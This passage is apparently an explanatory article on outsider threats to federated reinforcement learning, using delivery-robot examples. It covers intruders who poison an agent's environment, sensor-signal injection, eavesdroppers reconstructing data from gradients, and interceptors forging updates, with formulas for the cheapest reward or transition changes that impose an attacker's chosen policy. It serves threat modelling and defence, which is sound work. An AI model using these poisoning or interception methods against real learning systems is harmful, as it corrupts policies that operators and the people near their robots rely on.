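# Outsider attacks on federated reinforcement learning: manipulated environments and intercepted gradients

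## How federated reinforcement learning works and where outsiders can reach it

Federated reinforcement learning trains one decision-making policy across several machines without pooling the experience each gathers. It combines two older techniques, reinforcement learning and federated learning. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what happens and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model by sending a server their changes to the model but not their data. *Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), an early survey of the field, gives the example of self-driving vehicles. No single car encounters every kind of road and weather, but all of them brake, accelerate and steer, so each can benefit from what the others have learned without seeing their driving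 data.

When N honest agents each collect T samples from identical environments, the error in what they learn together can shrink in proportion to 1/√(NT) (Maity and Mitra, 2026, *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*). Four agents can therefore reach about half the error of one.

Outsiders can attack this arrangement in two places without belonging to the coalition. An intruder acts in an agent's environment, for instance by blocking a path, to change the experience the agent learns from. An eavesdropper reads the messages between the agents and the coordinating server and tries to work out the private data behind them.

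### One robot and two routes

For a robot that delivers parcels from a depot to a customer's door, the agent is the robot's control program. A state is the situation the agent is in, and this example needs only four: at the depot, at an open gate, at a shut gate, and at the door. An action is a choice available in a state. At the depot, for example, the robot can take the street or cut through a courtyard. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action, here minus one for every minute of travel.

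The street always takes eight minutes. The robot needs two minutes to reach a gate through the courtyard, and two more to reach the door if the gate is open. If the gate is shut, it has to turn back and go round, which takes another twelve. The transition dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. Suppose choosing the courtyard leads to an open gate nine times in ten and a shut gate otherwise. The robot does not know these probabilities and can only learn about them by driving. Each step of experience is a transition, which consists of a state, action, reward and next state, such as (depot, courtyard, −2, shut gate).

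A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward if it follows a certain policy. The action-value function, Q, gives the expected total if the agent takes a particular action first and then follows the policy. For the street, Q is −8. For the courtyard, it is −2 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−12) = −5, so the best policy is to take the courtyard. In longer tasks, designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

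### From transitions to a gradient

Realistic problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network with parameters θ replaces it. Training needs a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter.

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The agent adds up the reward of each trip and makes the actions taken on trips with high totals more likely. Qi and colleagues give the basic formula as $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\,\sum_t r(S_t,A_t)\right]$, where J is the expected total reward and π(A | S) is the probability of action A in state S. The first sum is the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely, and the second, the total reward, scales it. Suppose the robot's policy has a single parameter, in the usual logistic form, that raising this parameter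 makes the courtyard more likely, and that the robot currently takes each route half the time. A courtyard trip contributes 0.5 × (−14) = −7 with the gate shut and 0.5 × (−4) = −2 with it open, while a street trip contributes −0.5 × (−8) = +4. The average over many trips is +0.75, so training moves the robot towards the courtyard, even though every courtyard trip pushed the other way.

Q-learning estimates Q and derives the policy from it by choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state. After a transition from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it compares its current estimate with a target, the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. The difference is the error $\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)$, and the parameters move by $\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$, where α is the learning rate. If the robot finds the gate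 shut, the target is −2 − 12 = −14 and the current estimate is −5, so δ is −9. In a table with α = 0.1, the estimate drops to −5.9. This update is a semi-gradient because the algorithm holds the target fixed even though the target also depends on θ. According to *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026), such a step need not follow the gradient of any fixed objective, and training can oscillate or diverge. For security, this distinction matters less than the fact that in both methods the agent computes what it shares from particular states, actions and rewards.

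### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. With a coordinator in the middle, round k runs as follows.

1. The coordinator sends the current shared parameters, θᵏ, to the agents. An agent that joins late downloads the same model.
2. Each agent i starts from θᵏ, acts in its own environment, records transitions and trains on them. It ends with its own parameters, θᵢᵏ.
3. Each agent sends an update to the coordinator, either those parameters or a gradient.
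4. The coordinator combines the updates.
5. The coordinator sends the result back. An agent may adopt it outright or blend it with its own model, and the next round begins.

The standard way to combine the parameters of N agents is to multiply each agent's by a weight w and add up the results:

$$\theta^{k+1}=w_1\theta_1^{k}+w_2\theta_2^{k}+\dots+w_N\theta_N^{k}.$$

No weight is negative and together they come to 1, which makes the new model an average of the old ones.

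In federated averaging, the most common scheme, each agent's weight is its share of the data. If three robots have recorded 500, 300 and 200 transitions and hold the values 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5 for some parameter, the new shared value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.13. Without the third robot it would have been about 0.29, so whatever happened in that robot's surroundings now affects the other two.

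Each agent sends out its update but keeps its transitions on the device. Whether the update consists of parameters or a gradient makes less difference than it may seem. An agent that takes one plain gradient step returns θᵏ plus or minus the learning rate times the gradient, so anyone who has seen both θᵏ and the agent's reply and knows the learning rate can recover the gradient by subtraction. If the agent takes many local steps, the difference gives only the sum of those steps.

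Qi and colleagues call this arrangement horizontal, meaning that each agent has its own environment but all agents have the same possible states and actions. In the vertical form, the agents share one environment and each observes part of it, so a single intruder in that environment could affect every agent's data at once. Qi and colleagues found few vertical systems in 2021, and the recent systems described below are horizontal.

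### What these systems are for

Robot navigation is a natural use of federated reinforcement learning. *Beyond Easy Clients* (Tun, Thwal and colleagues, 2026) describes training eight simulated wheeled robots to reach a goal without a map. Four practised in an empty arena, two among randomly placed pillars and two in a fixed grid of pillars. States, actions and rewards were the same for all the robots, and only the transition dynamics differed. Each robot had an actor, the network that holds the policy, and a critic, a network that estimates values and guides the actor's training. In each of 60 rounds, after 300,000 steps of local driving, the robots sent only their actors to the coordinator. Each actor contained roughly 98,000 numbers, based on the reported layer sizes.

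Their own rule gives more weight to robots whose training improved the shared policy, especially in hard environments. With this rule, the shared policy reached the goal in 75.5% of test runs, against 68.7% with equal weights. Federation did not automatically help, since a robot trained alone among reshuffled pillars succeeded in 68.8% of runs, although it did worse than the equally weighted group in two unfamiliar layouts.

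Tun and colleagues also made one robot defective by replacing its actions with random ones, to imitate a broken motor. To the learner, this resembles a change in the transition dynamics, because a command no longer has its usual effect. The average success rate fell to 55.0% with equal weights but was 75.6% with their own rule. This was a fault, not an attack, and an intruder who knew the rule might do more damage than a broken motor. Still, the coordinator had no direct way to identify the defective robot.

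The same scheme is now used to train language models. *FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed for data owners who will not send worked reasoning in code, medicine or finance to a central trainer, because it is often confidential. The state is a prompt together with the text written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model writes several answers to each prompt, earns a reward of 1 for each correct one and 0 otherwise, and learns from how each answer compares with the rest of its group. To save bandwidth, the owners train and send only small adapter matrices added to a frozen model. In tests with five data owners and four models of 3 to 11 billion parameters, FGRPO scored 0.7 to 3 percentage points above the best standard federated method on a set of reasoning problems.

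| System | Leaves the device | Stays on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation (Tun and colleagues) | Actor parameters; average return before and after local training | Sensor readings, transitions, critic |
| Language-model training (Chen and colleagues) | Adapter parameters; one average reward | Prompts, answers, individual rewards |
| Federated Q-learning (Maity and Mitra) | Estimated targets for the table of Q-values | States, actions and rewards along each trajectory |

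The coordinator uses the average returns in the first two rows to set the weights, and these returns depend on the environment, which an intruder can influence. Tun and colleagues write that no client reveals the layout of its workplace, since only parameters leave it. However, their method also sends the return of the shared policy before local training, because a low return indicates a difficult site. An eavesdropper could therefore learn something about how difficult the site is, though not its layout.

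The number of messages also varies. In Maity and Mitra's method, each agent condenses a long stretch of experience into one update, so communication grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents and samples. An eavesdropper would have fewer messages to read, each summarising more experience.

### Poisoning without a stored dataset

Poisoning means corrupting what a model learns from. In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labeled with correct answers, the textbook case is label flipping. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) describes participants who relabel all their handwritten 1s as 7s so that the shared model misreads 1s. This attack requires access to a stored dataset, which in federated learning is on a participant's device.

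The delivery robot has no such dataset. It collects data as it drives, so whoever controls the gate can influence what it records. If someone shuts the gate half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the value of the courtyard route falls from −5 to −9, below the street's −8, and the policy gradient from the earlier example changes from +0.75 to −0.25. Any shutting rate above 40% reverses the choice. The intruder does this without changing any files or code. Every transition the robot recorded really happened, so a check for corrupted records would find nothing wrong.

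Manipulating the environment also creates a feedback effect that label flipping lacks. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent's own policy generates the distribution of its data (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Once the robot prefers the street, it visits the courtyard less and collects less of the evidence that could correct its estimate, even after the intruder has left. Q-learning's guarantee of finding the right values assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but a robot has reasons not to do this while delivering parcels.

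Federated reinforcement learning can also rely on stored data, as supervised learning does. The language-model system of Chen and colleagues uses stored prompts and reference answers, and a false reference answer would reverse rewards much as a flipped label misleads a classifier. The model generates new answers during training, but an intruder has no physical environment to manipulate and would have to gain access to the prompts or the program that grades the answers.

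### Where the category of outsiders comes from

The division into insiders and outsiders is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues count the server and the participants of a federated system as insiders, including a curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from the updates. They count eavesdroppers on the channel and users of the finished model as outsiders. They focus on insiders because these are generally the stronger attackers. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) similarly says that insiders may alter the model or infer information, while outsiders usually try only to infer information and so threaten privacy but rarely affect what the model learns.

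Reinforcement learning changes this because the environment supplies the training data but lies outside the coalition. Qi and colleagues describe two resulting threats in two sentences near the end of their survey. The first is intruders who hide in an agent's environment and manipulate its transitions to achieve specific goals, for which they cite no prior work. The second is eavesdroppers who listen to the traffic between agent and coordinator and may infer sensitive information from parameters and gradients. Here they cite work by Zhu, Liu and Han on recovering training data from gradients. They then call for technology to detect and prevent such attacks, without going further.

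The only countermeasure in that passage concerns insiders. Qi and colleagues suggest regular safety assessments of all participants and penalties for those who score below a threshold. This could limit the damage an intruder does to the shared policy, but it would penalize an honest agent whose environment the intruder had altered.

Qi and colleagues also describe an eavesdropper, but in their account of a round, the agents encrypt their parameters before sending them. Elsewhere in the survey, they say that one feature of federated learning is that nobody can infer the original data from an intercepted transmission. An eavesdropper therefore needs a gap in that protection to learn anything, such as an unencrypted link or a point on the route where the messages have already been decrypted. Qi and colleagues do not specify which they have in mind.

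## Deciding which outsiders to defend against

A threat model is a written list of the attackers a system has to withstand and what each can do. Without one, a coalition can spend its whole security budget on encryption while anyone can still change what a robot learns by tampering with a gate in its environment. The list should also name the attackers the members have decided not to defend against, so nobody later mistakes an accepted risk for an oversight.

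The standard vocabulary covers only part of what such a coalition needs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Its six capabilities include control of the training data, the model and the source code, but not acting in a learner's surroundings or reading messages in transit. It discusses privacy mainly for models already in use, whereas an eavesdropper listens during training. A coalition can classify outsiders more easily by starting with their position, which mostly determines what they can read and change.

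### Goal, knowledge and budget

An attacker may want a worse policy, a particular policy or private data. Researchers disagree about which of the first two is harder to achieve. Lyu and colleagues hold that an attacker who wants a specific outcome has the harder task. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, argue the reverse for reinforcement learning. They argue that an attacker who wants the lowest possible reward must first find the worst behaviour, which is as hard as the agent's own learning problem, and then steer the agent there. Someone who only wants robots out of a courtyard already knows which policy to aim for. The disagreement is largely about how much damage the attacker wants to do, since doing some damage is much easier than doing the most possible.

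Sun and colleagues also separate knowledge of the environment from knowledge of the learner. Their omniscient attacker has both. A white-box attacker knows the learner's algorithm and parameters but not the transition dynamics, and a black-box attacker knows neither and has to learn by watching. In early work such as *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), the attacker knows the dynamics in advance. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) drops that assumption by estimating what the attack needs from samples, and tests the attack in a maze. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who starts out knowing neither environment nor learner and, with well-chosen settings, needs not much more tampering than a fully informed one. A coalition should therefore not count on keeping its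 algorithm secret. However, these less informed attackers still had access to what they attacked, and the one in the 2021 paper could change the agent's rewards.

Sun and colleagues' attack budget limits how many training iterations the attacker may interfere with and how much they may change in each. For an intruder, both limits are physical. In the earlier example, the gate is shut by chance on 10% of trips, and the robot comes to prefer the street once that rate passes 40%. Someone who is present for a fraction p of the trips and shuts the gate every time raises the rate to 0.1 + 0.9p, which passes 0.4 when p is above one third. The members then have to judge whether a person could stand in that courtyard for more than a third of a robot's trips, week after week, without anyone complaining.

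### Where an outsider can stand

An intruder in a robot's physical surroundings can see what any passer-by sees, such as its routes and habits, and can change what actually happens next. Sun and colleagues consider the power to alter an environment's transition probabilities often unrealistic. Their attacker instead sits between the environment and the learner, and rewrites the recorded states, actions or rewards before the agent trains on them. This may well be easier in a recommender system, one of their examples, where an attacker could fake a click. With a delivery robot, changing the environment is easier, because anyone can shut a gate but rewriting the robot's records requires a break-in.

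An attacker who alters the signal into a sensor is in a separate position, because the gate stays open but the robot records it as shut. Sensors generally cannot check where a signal came from. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes that a sensor can remain exposed even where cryptography protects other parts of the system. The attacker in *Sensor Security* (2022) gets only brief access near the device and touches neither hardware nor software, but can inject sound, infrared, visible light or a magnetic field. Most of the studies reviewed in *SoK* (2025) likewise assume no physical access to the sensor. The 2019 taxonomy leaves out the crudest case, visible light aimed at a camera, because the attacker is then manipulating the quantity the camera measures, but a robot operator has no reason to leave it out.

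How precisely an attacker can control the signal affects which goals it can achieve. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) assumes an attacker limited only by transmission power and grades attacks from disrupting the readings to injecting any waveform exactly. Disruption may be enough to worsen the learned policy, but an attacker who wants to impose a specific policy must control which state the robot records.

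Attackers can similarly interfere with the commands a controller sends to the motors. The attack in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires only control of the communication between agent and environment, with no prior knowledge of either. This threat matters more for a robot steered by radio from a remote computer than for one with its controller on board.

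An eavesdropper on the link to the coordinator can read the updates going up and the shared model coming down without changing anything, unless encryption prevents it. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, calls this a passive attack. Gradient inversion can also be what Shirey calls an off-line attack, in which the attacker collects data from the target and analyses it on another machine. An attacker could record updates today and apply a better reconstruction method years later, without the coalition noticing.

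An active interceptor on the same link can modify, replay or remove messages, which Lyu and colleagues list among the powers of a malicious adversary. If the coordinator cannot tell a forged update from a real one, the interceptor has the same influence as a dishonest member, without having joined. It can replay an old update without forging anything if the coordinator fails to check which round a message belongs to. Removing messages alone can stop training, since Qi and colleagues warn that a coordinator that waits for every participant may wait indefinitely for one that cannot upload. Tampering with the model sent to a robot is worse for that robot than tampering with one robot's update, because the robot receives the false model directly, while the coordinator averages a false update with the others.

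### The bought device

Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that is hard to classify as an insider or outsider attack. An attacker buys a device that takes part in federated reinforcement learning and feeds false signals to its sensors. Ma and colleagues call such agents corrupted, and a later survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls them malicious. But nothing inside the device has changed. Its software trains as designed on the false sensor data and sends the resulting update unaltered.

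Shirey decides such cases by authorisation. An insider has permission to use the system's resources but uses them in a way that whoever gave the permission did not approve, while an outsider has no permission. This test can be applied to the bought device only once the coalition has said who or what it admits. If it admits owners, the buyer is an insider using an intruder's method. If it admits devices, with their keys sealed in the hardware, the buyer is an outsider, who may own the machine but has no authority over its updates.

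Whether an attacker is labelled an intruder or an insider matters less for defence than which parts of the device they control. A check that the device runs unmodified software would catch a buyer who rewrites the training code, but not one who shines a lamp into the camera. Vetting new owners might catch both, but not a stranger with the same lamp. One workable convention is to treat the buyer as an intruder as long as they manipulate only what reaches the sensors, and as an insider once they can read or alter the model inside. Even as an intruder, the buyer is stronger than a stranger, because they can keep the device at home and experiment on it for as long as they like.

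### When an insider result applies to an outsider

Most evidence about attacks on federated systems concerns insiders. A result from these attacks applies to an outsider only if the outsider can read what the insider read, change what the insider changed, and do both in time. Otherwise, the result shows only what the outsider could do with more access.

The method Ma and colleagues tested fails this condition for most intruders, although their example of the bought device suggests otherwise. In the version for agents with a critic, the attacker sees the agent's true rewards and current policy. The attacker trains a private critic on the true rewards, uses it to calculate which change in the rewards would do the most harm, and lets the agent send the coordinator a second critic trained on the false rewards. An honest device would produce that second critic by itself once its rewards were false.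 But a stranger with a lamp would still need a copy of the policy to calculate the change, and a way to create a sensor reading that yields exactly the chosen reward. Ma and colleagues' finding that one poisoned agent can degrade a group of three or four is good evidence that false experience spreads through averaging, but it does not measure what a stranger could achieve.

Gradient-inversion studies mostly place the attacker at the server. In the summary of attacks by Lyu and colleagues, the server is the only party that reconstructs training inputs. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give their attacker access to the central server, an identical copy of its model and 0.3% of the training data. The attack also uses a separate model, trained beforehand, that predicts the next state. He and Anle speak of hijacking uploaded gradients as well, which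 sounds more like an eavesdropper. For their result to hold on one robot's link, several conditions have to be met:

- The eavesdropper can read the link.
- The message carries that robot's own gradient and not a sum over several robots.
- The eavesdropper also captures the model on its way down.
- The prior data comes from somewhere, perhaps public records or weeks of following a robot around.

Encrypting the whole route violates the first condition, so the result no longer applies to the eavesdropper, though it still applies to the server.

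The same reasoning applies to an interceptor. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a full-knowledge attacker knows every agent's update and the rule for combining them, while a partial-knowledge attacker knows the rule and only the updates of the agents they control. If they know the rule, an interceptor next to the coordinator might have full knowledge, and one on a single robot's link might have partial knowledge. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that an attack calculated from honest updates has to wait for the slowest participant and may miss the upload. An interceptor who wants to read nine updates before altering the tenth would also have to wait, and might run out of time.

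### Are outsiders the lesser threat?

Outsiders are usually treated as a lesser threat because they have fewer powers than insiders. An intruder who manipulates an agent's environment can influence its update only through an honest training step, which restricts what the update can contain, and an eavesdropper can't change the update at all. Encryption blocks much of what an outsider could do on the communication link, and someone tampering with environments in person can only be in one place at a time. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists several things an external attacker can do, including intercepting communication, inferring private information and building a malicious replica of the model. However, its breakdown of which attackers mount which class of attack includes only participants and the server.

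Chen, Zhao and colleagues add that even insiders do less harm under practical conditions than in idealised experiments. They calculate that if the coordinator picks 10 of 100 members at random each round, an attacker must control 71 members to have a 99% chance of holding at least four of the ten places. The chance that the coordinator picks a given member five rounds in a row is one in 100,000.

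This reassurance depends on random selection from a large membership. According to Lyu and colleagues, federations of businesses typically have only a handful of participants, which can take part frequently. If ten robots all report in every round, an attacker who reaches one of them is present in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also treat updates from compromised members as the only means of poisoning, and expect few such members because breaking into devices is costly. An intruder can use one gate on a shared route to distort the updates of several honest robots at once, without breaking into anything.

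Membership rules do not stop outsiders either. An intruder never applies to join, so it bypasses the joining mechanism that Qi and colleagues call the "first line of defense" against malicious attackers. If the coordinator expels one robot for its strange updates, the intruder can move on to another. Outsiders also have some powers that insiders lack. A member firm fully controls its own robot but cannot control a gate across town unless it sends somebody there, and then it is acting as an intruder.

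The usual ranking of attackers seems right for a service with millions of phones. If the coalition instead has a few machines working in public places, intruders belong near the top, and the rank of an eavesdropper or interceptor depends mainly on how well the coalition protects its links.

### Ten delivery robots

Suppose several firms run a total of ten delivery robots. In each round, every robot takes one gradient step and reports to the coordinator, which gives each report a weight of 0.1. The shared policy has one parameter for choosing between street and courtyard, and the travel times are the same as before. Four robots, from two firms, pass through the same courtyard gate, and the other six each use a separate gate. Two robots connect through a depot gateway that decrypts their messages and forwards them unprotected. The recorded states include delivery addresses.

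| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Knows at the start | Budget | Goal and possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder at the shared gate | Movements of four robots | Transitions of four robots | The courtyard, not the policy | Hours on the spot | Chosen policy: all ten avoid courtyards |
| Intruder with a lamp | Movements of one robot | One robot's camera readings | Roughly how the camera works | Short spells near the robot | Worse policy: slower learning |
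| Buyer of one enrolled robot | Its surroundings and behaviour | All its sensor readings | The device, perhaps its model | Price of the robot, then unlimited time | Worse policy, and more if they get inside |
| Eavesdropper after the gateway | Two robots' updates, the shared model | Nothing | Maps and some addresses | Storage and computing | Private data: addresses on two robots |
| Interceptor after the gateway | The same messages | Two updates, and the model sent to two robots | Message format, perhaps the weights | Must act before the round closes | Worse or chosen policy, or stalled training |
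| Curious server (insider, for comparison) | All ten updates | Nothing, since it follows the protocol | Shared model and weights | Storage and computing | Private data: addresses on all ten |

The harm at the shared gate can be calculated. A robot that tries each route half the time and finds its gate shut at rate x contributes an average gradient of 1 − 2.5x, which gives the earlier +0.75 at the normal rate of 0.1. With six robots at that normal rate and four at the intruder's gate, the combined gradient is

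$$\frac{6\times 0.75+4\,(1-2.5x)}{10}=0.85-x.$$

Once the four robots find the gate shut on more than 85% of trips, every round pushes all ten robots away from courtyards, including the six whose gates work normally. To reach that rate, the intruder has to be present on five sixths of the trips, whereas one third would have been enough against a robot learning alone. Averaging means the attack requires more effort, but it also spreads the effect to robots the intruder has never been near.

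Deceiving one robot's camera is not enough to turn the combined gradient against the courtyard. Even if a lamp makes every gate look shut, so that the robot always turns back, the combined gradient is (9 × 0.75 − 1.5)/10 = 0.525, which still favours the courtyard. The buyer faces the same limit if they falsify only the gate, but may do considerably more if they can also falsify the travel times from which the robot calculates its reward. The interceptor has no such limit unless the coordinator caps the size of updates, because adding any amount to each of the two robots' updates moves the average by a fifth of that amount.

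Attackers can also cooperate. An eavesdropper with a copy of the shared model could tell the intruder at the gate how close the robots are to abandoning the courtyard, so the intruder would know when it is safe to leave.

On these assumptions, the coalition should deal with the gateway first. End-to-end encryption and authentication between the robots and the coordinator would stop the eavesdropper there from reading messages and the interceptor from forging them, and a round number inside each message would expose replays. The interceptor could still drop messages, so the coordinator also needs a deadline after which it finishes the round without the missing robots. The coalition should turn next to the shared gate, which cryptography can't protect and where one person can redirect all ten robots. The lamp can probably wait. The members should repeat the calculation whenever routes change.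 If a fifth robot starts using the shared gate, for example, the threshold falls from 85% to 70%, and the intruder needs to be present for only two thirds of the trips.

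## How an intruder changes what one agent learns

The attacker's general problem is to find the smallest change to an environment that makes an agent learn a policy of the attacker's choice. The 40% threshold at the courtyard gate solves a small case of it. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), in which the attacker knows the dynamics in advance, formulates the general problem as an optimisation problem.

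The attacker picks a target policy, π†, which assigns one action to each state. They then look for the smallest change that makes π† better than every other policy of this kind by at least a margin ε:

$$\rho(\pi_\dagger)\ge\rho(\pi)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\pi\neq\pi_\dagger.$$

Here ρ is the average reward per step in the changed environment over the long run. The margin prevents a tie, in which the agent might settle on either policy. If P gives the original transition probabilities and P̂ the changed ones, the cost of the attack is

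$$\left(\sum_{s,a}\Big(\sum_{s'}\big|\hat P(s,a,s')-P(s,a,s')\big|\Big)^{p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The inner sum measures how far the attacker has shifted the outcomes of one action in one state, from 0 for no change to 2 for entirely different outcomes. The outer sum combines these shifts over all states and actions. With p = 1 it adds them up, and as p grows towards infinity only the largest one counts.

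A low attack cost represents stealth, since small changes should be harder to notice, but it does not measure the attacker's effort. A subtle change to a single junction may have a low cost yet take all day to make, while a badly parked van can change the outcome of many actions at once with little effort.

### Two routes and some obstacles

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. It receives a reward of 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for a failed attempt. Each trip takes two steps, one to attempt the delivery and one to return to the depot. The short route succeeds with probability 0.9 and the long one with probability 0.7, so their average rewards are 0.45 and 0.35 per step.

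An intruder puts obstacles on the short route that cut its success rate to 0.6. The short route's average reward drops to 0.30, which is 0.05 less than the long route's, so the robot learns to take the long route. Yet every reward it reads is true, because it does fail on four short trips in ten.

The intruder has lowered the probability of success and raised the probability of failure by 0.3 each, for a total change of 0.6. The value of p doesn't affect this total because the intruder changed only one action in one state. If the intruder clears the obstacles after training and the robot keeps to the long route, the robot earns 0.10 less per step than it could, a loss of more than a fifth.

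### Checking one state at a time

The attacker only has to compare the target policy with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. With two actions per state, the target has four neighbours in an environment with four states and 100 in one with 100 states. Comparing it with all other policies would take 15 comparisons in the small environment and about 10³⁰ in the large one, which is far too many.

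Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of the same work, give an identity that helps to explain this. For a neighbour that takes action a in state s,

$$\rho(\pi_\dagger)-\rho(\text{neighbour})=\mu(s)\,\big(V(s)-Q(s,a)\big),$$

where μ(s) is the share of steps the neighbour spends in s. The bracket is what the agent loses by taking action a once and then returning to the target policy. In the two-route example, the robot spends half its steps at the depot. Before the attack, one short trip gains it 0.2 over a long one, and half of that is the difference of 0.10 between the averages.

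If the target policy beats all its neighbours, changing its action in any one state loses reward. A policy that differs from the target in several states loses reward at each of them, so it cannot beat the target. The 2020 paper also proves that a target that beats every neighbour by ε beats every other policy by ε.

### Why changing rewards is easier than changing transitions

An attacker who can set rewards freely can always impose the target policy. Rewards do not affect where a given policy leads the agent, so the attacker can work out in advance how often each policy visits each state. They then deduct enough from every action outside the target policy. The required deduction is

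$$\chi_\varepsilon(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho(\text{neighbour})-\rho(\pi_\dagger)+\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right\},$$

with all quantities taken from the original environment. For the short route, this gives (0.45 − 0.35 + 0.05)/0.5 = 0.3. These deductions put an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest reward attack. The lower limit is α/2 times the largest deduction, where α measures how much the possible next states of different actions overlap. In the two-route example α is zero, because the depot leads only to outcomes and outcomes lead only to the depot, so the lower limit has no force.

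The guarantee fails if rewards must stay within fixed bounds, as Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) note in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, citing work by Rangi and colleagues. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies the same question for linear Markov decision processes, whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

An attacker who can change only transitions has to make do with the rewards already there. If a failed delivery paid as much as a successful one, no obstacle could influence the robot's choice. Even when rewards differ, the difference limits what the attacker can achieve:

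| What the attacker changes | Change needed for a margin of 0.05 | Cost with p = 1 | Cost with p = ∞ | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the short route | 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Success rates of both routes | 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.7 to 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Reward for choosing the short route | 0 to −0.3 | 0.3, in units of reward | 0.3, in units of reward | No limit |

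The attack in the middle row looks smaller when measured only by its largest change, but the intruder would have to make the long route more reliable. Few people can do that to a delivery route unnoticed, so it is harder than leaving an obstacle in a street, which anyone can do.

Changing transitions is also harder to calculate. Each change alters how often the agent visits every state, so the problem is no longer convex, and a search can get stuck at a solution that isn't the cheapest. The 2020 paper does give a condition under which an attack certainly exists. The attacker finds the state with the lowest value under the target policy and redirects every competing action towards it. In the two-route example, that state is a failed delivery. This works if, for each action that needs changing,

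$$R(s,\pi_\dagger(s))-R(s,a)+B(s)-V_{\min}-\delta\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\ \ge\ \varepsilon\,(1+D).$$

The first two terms compare the immediate rewards of the target action and its competitor. B(s) is the expected value of the next state under the target policy, and V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest state values. The attacker must leave at least a fraction δ of every original transition probability in place, so no possible transition disappears. D is the largest expected number of steps from any one state to another.

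For the two routes, with δ close to zero, the left side of the condition is 0.7, and D, the expected number of steps from a successful delivery to the next failure, is about 6.7. The condition therefore guarantees an attack for margins up to about 0.09, although completely blocking the short route achieves a margin of 0.35. A defender can't conclude that an environment is safe just because it fails the condition.

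### Simulations and the joint attack

The main test environment in the 2020 paper is a chain of four states in which the agent moves left or right. A move goes as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands in a random state. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and the researchers varied the reward of the fourth between −5 and 5. The attacker's target policy was to move right in every state. Reward poisoning succeeded at every margin tested, up to 1, but larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. Dynamics poisoning had no solution for margins above 0.85.

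In their extended version, Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker change rewards and transitions together, with a penalty of C_r per unit of reward changed and C_p per unit of transition probability changed. Each unit of probability moved from a good next state to the worst one lowers an action's value by the discount factor times the difference between the two states' values. Lowering the action's value by one unit this way adds 2C_p divided by that product to the penalty, while doing it by cutting the reward adds C_r. The attack behind their upper bound on the penalty changes transitions wherever that adds less, then makes up the rest with rewards.

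In their simulations, Rakhsha and colleagues set C_r to 3 and C_p to 1. With these weights and almost no discounting, removing one unit of value from the short route has an attack cost of 2 through obstacles and 3 through rewards. An attacker who wants a margin of 0.40 cannot reach it by obstructing the short route alone. The attacker can instead reduce the route's success rate almost to zero at a cost of 1.8, then deduct 0.1 from its reward for another 0.3. The total is 2.1, compared with 3.0 for a pure reward attack.

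The simulations used the chain and a navigation task with nine states, both with a discount factor of 0.99. In both, the joint attack could require much smaller changes than either attack alone. On the chain, the attack through transitions alone now failed above a margin of 0.75. For a chain of 100 states, computing the reward attack took 0.6 seconds, the transition attack 127 seconds and the joint attack 273 seconds. Even with 100 states, these environments are tiny, and the attacker knew their exact rewards and transition probabilities. An attacker would have time for the computation but might not be able to get those numbers for a real street.

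### Poisoning before planning and during learning

The analysis so far applies to a planning agent, which receives a complete description of the environment, including every reward and transition probability, and calculates the best policy from it. The attacker changes this description once, before the agent starts.

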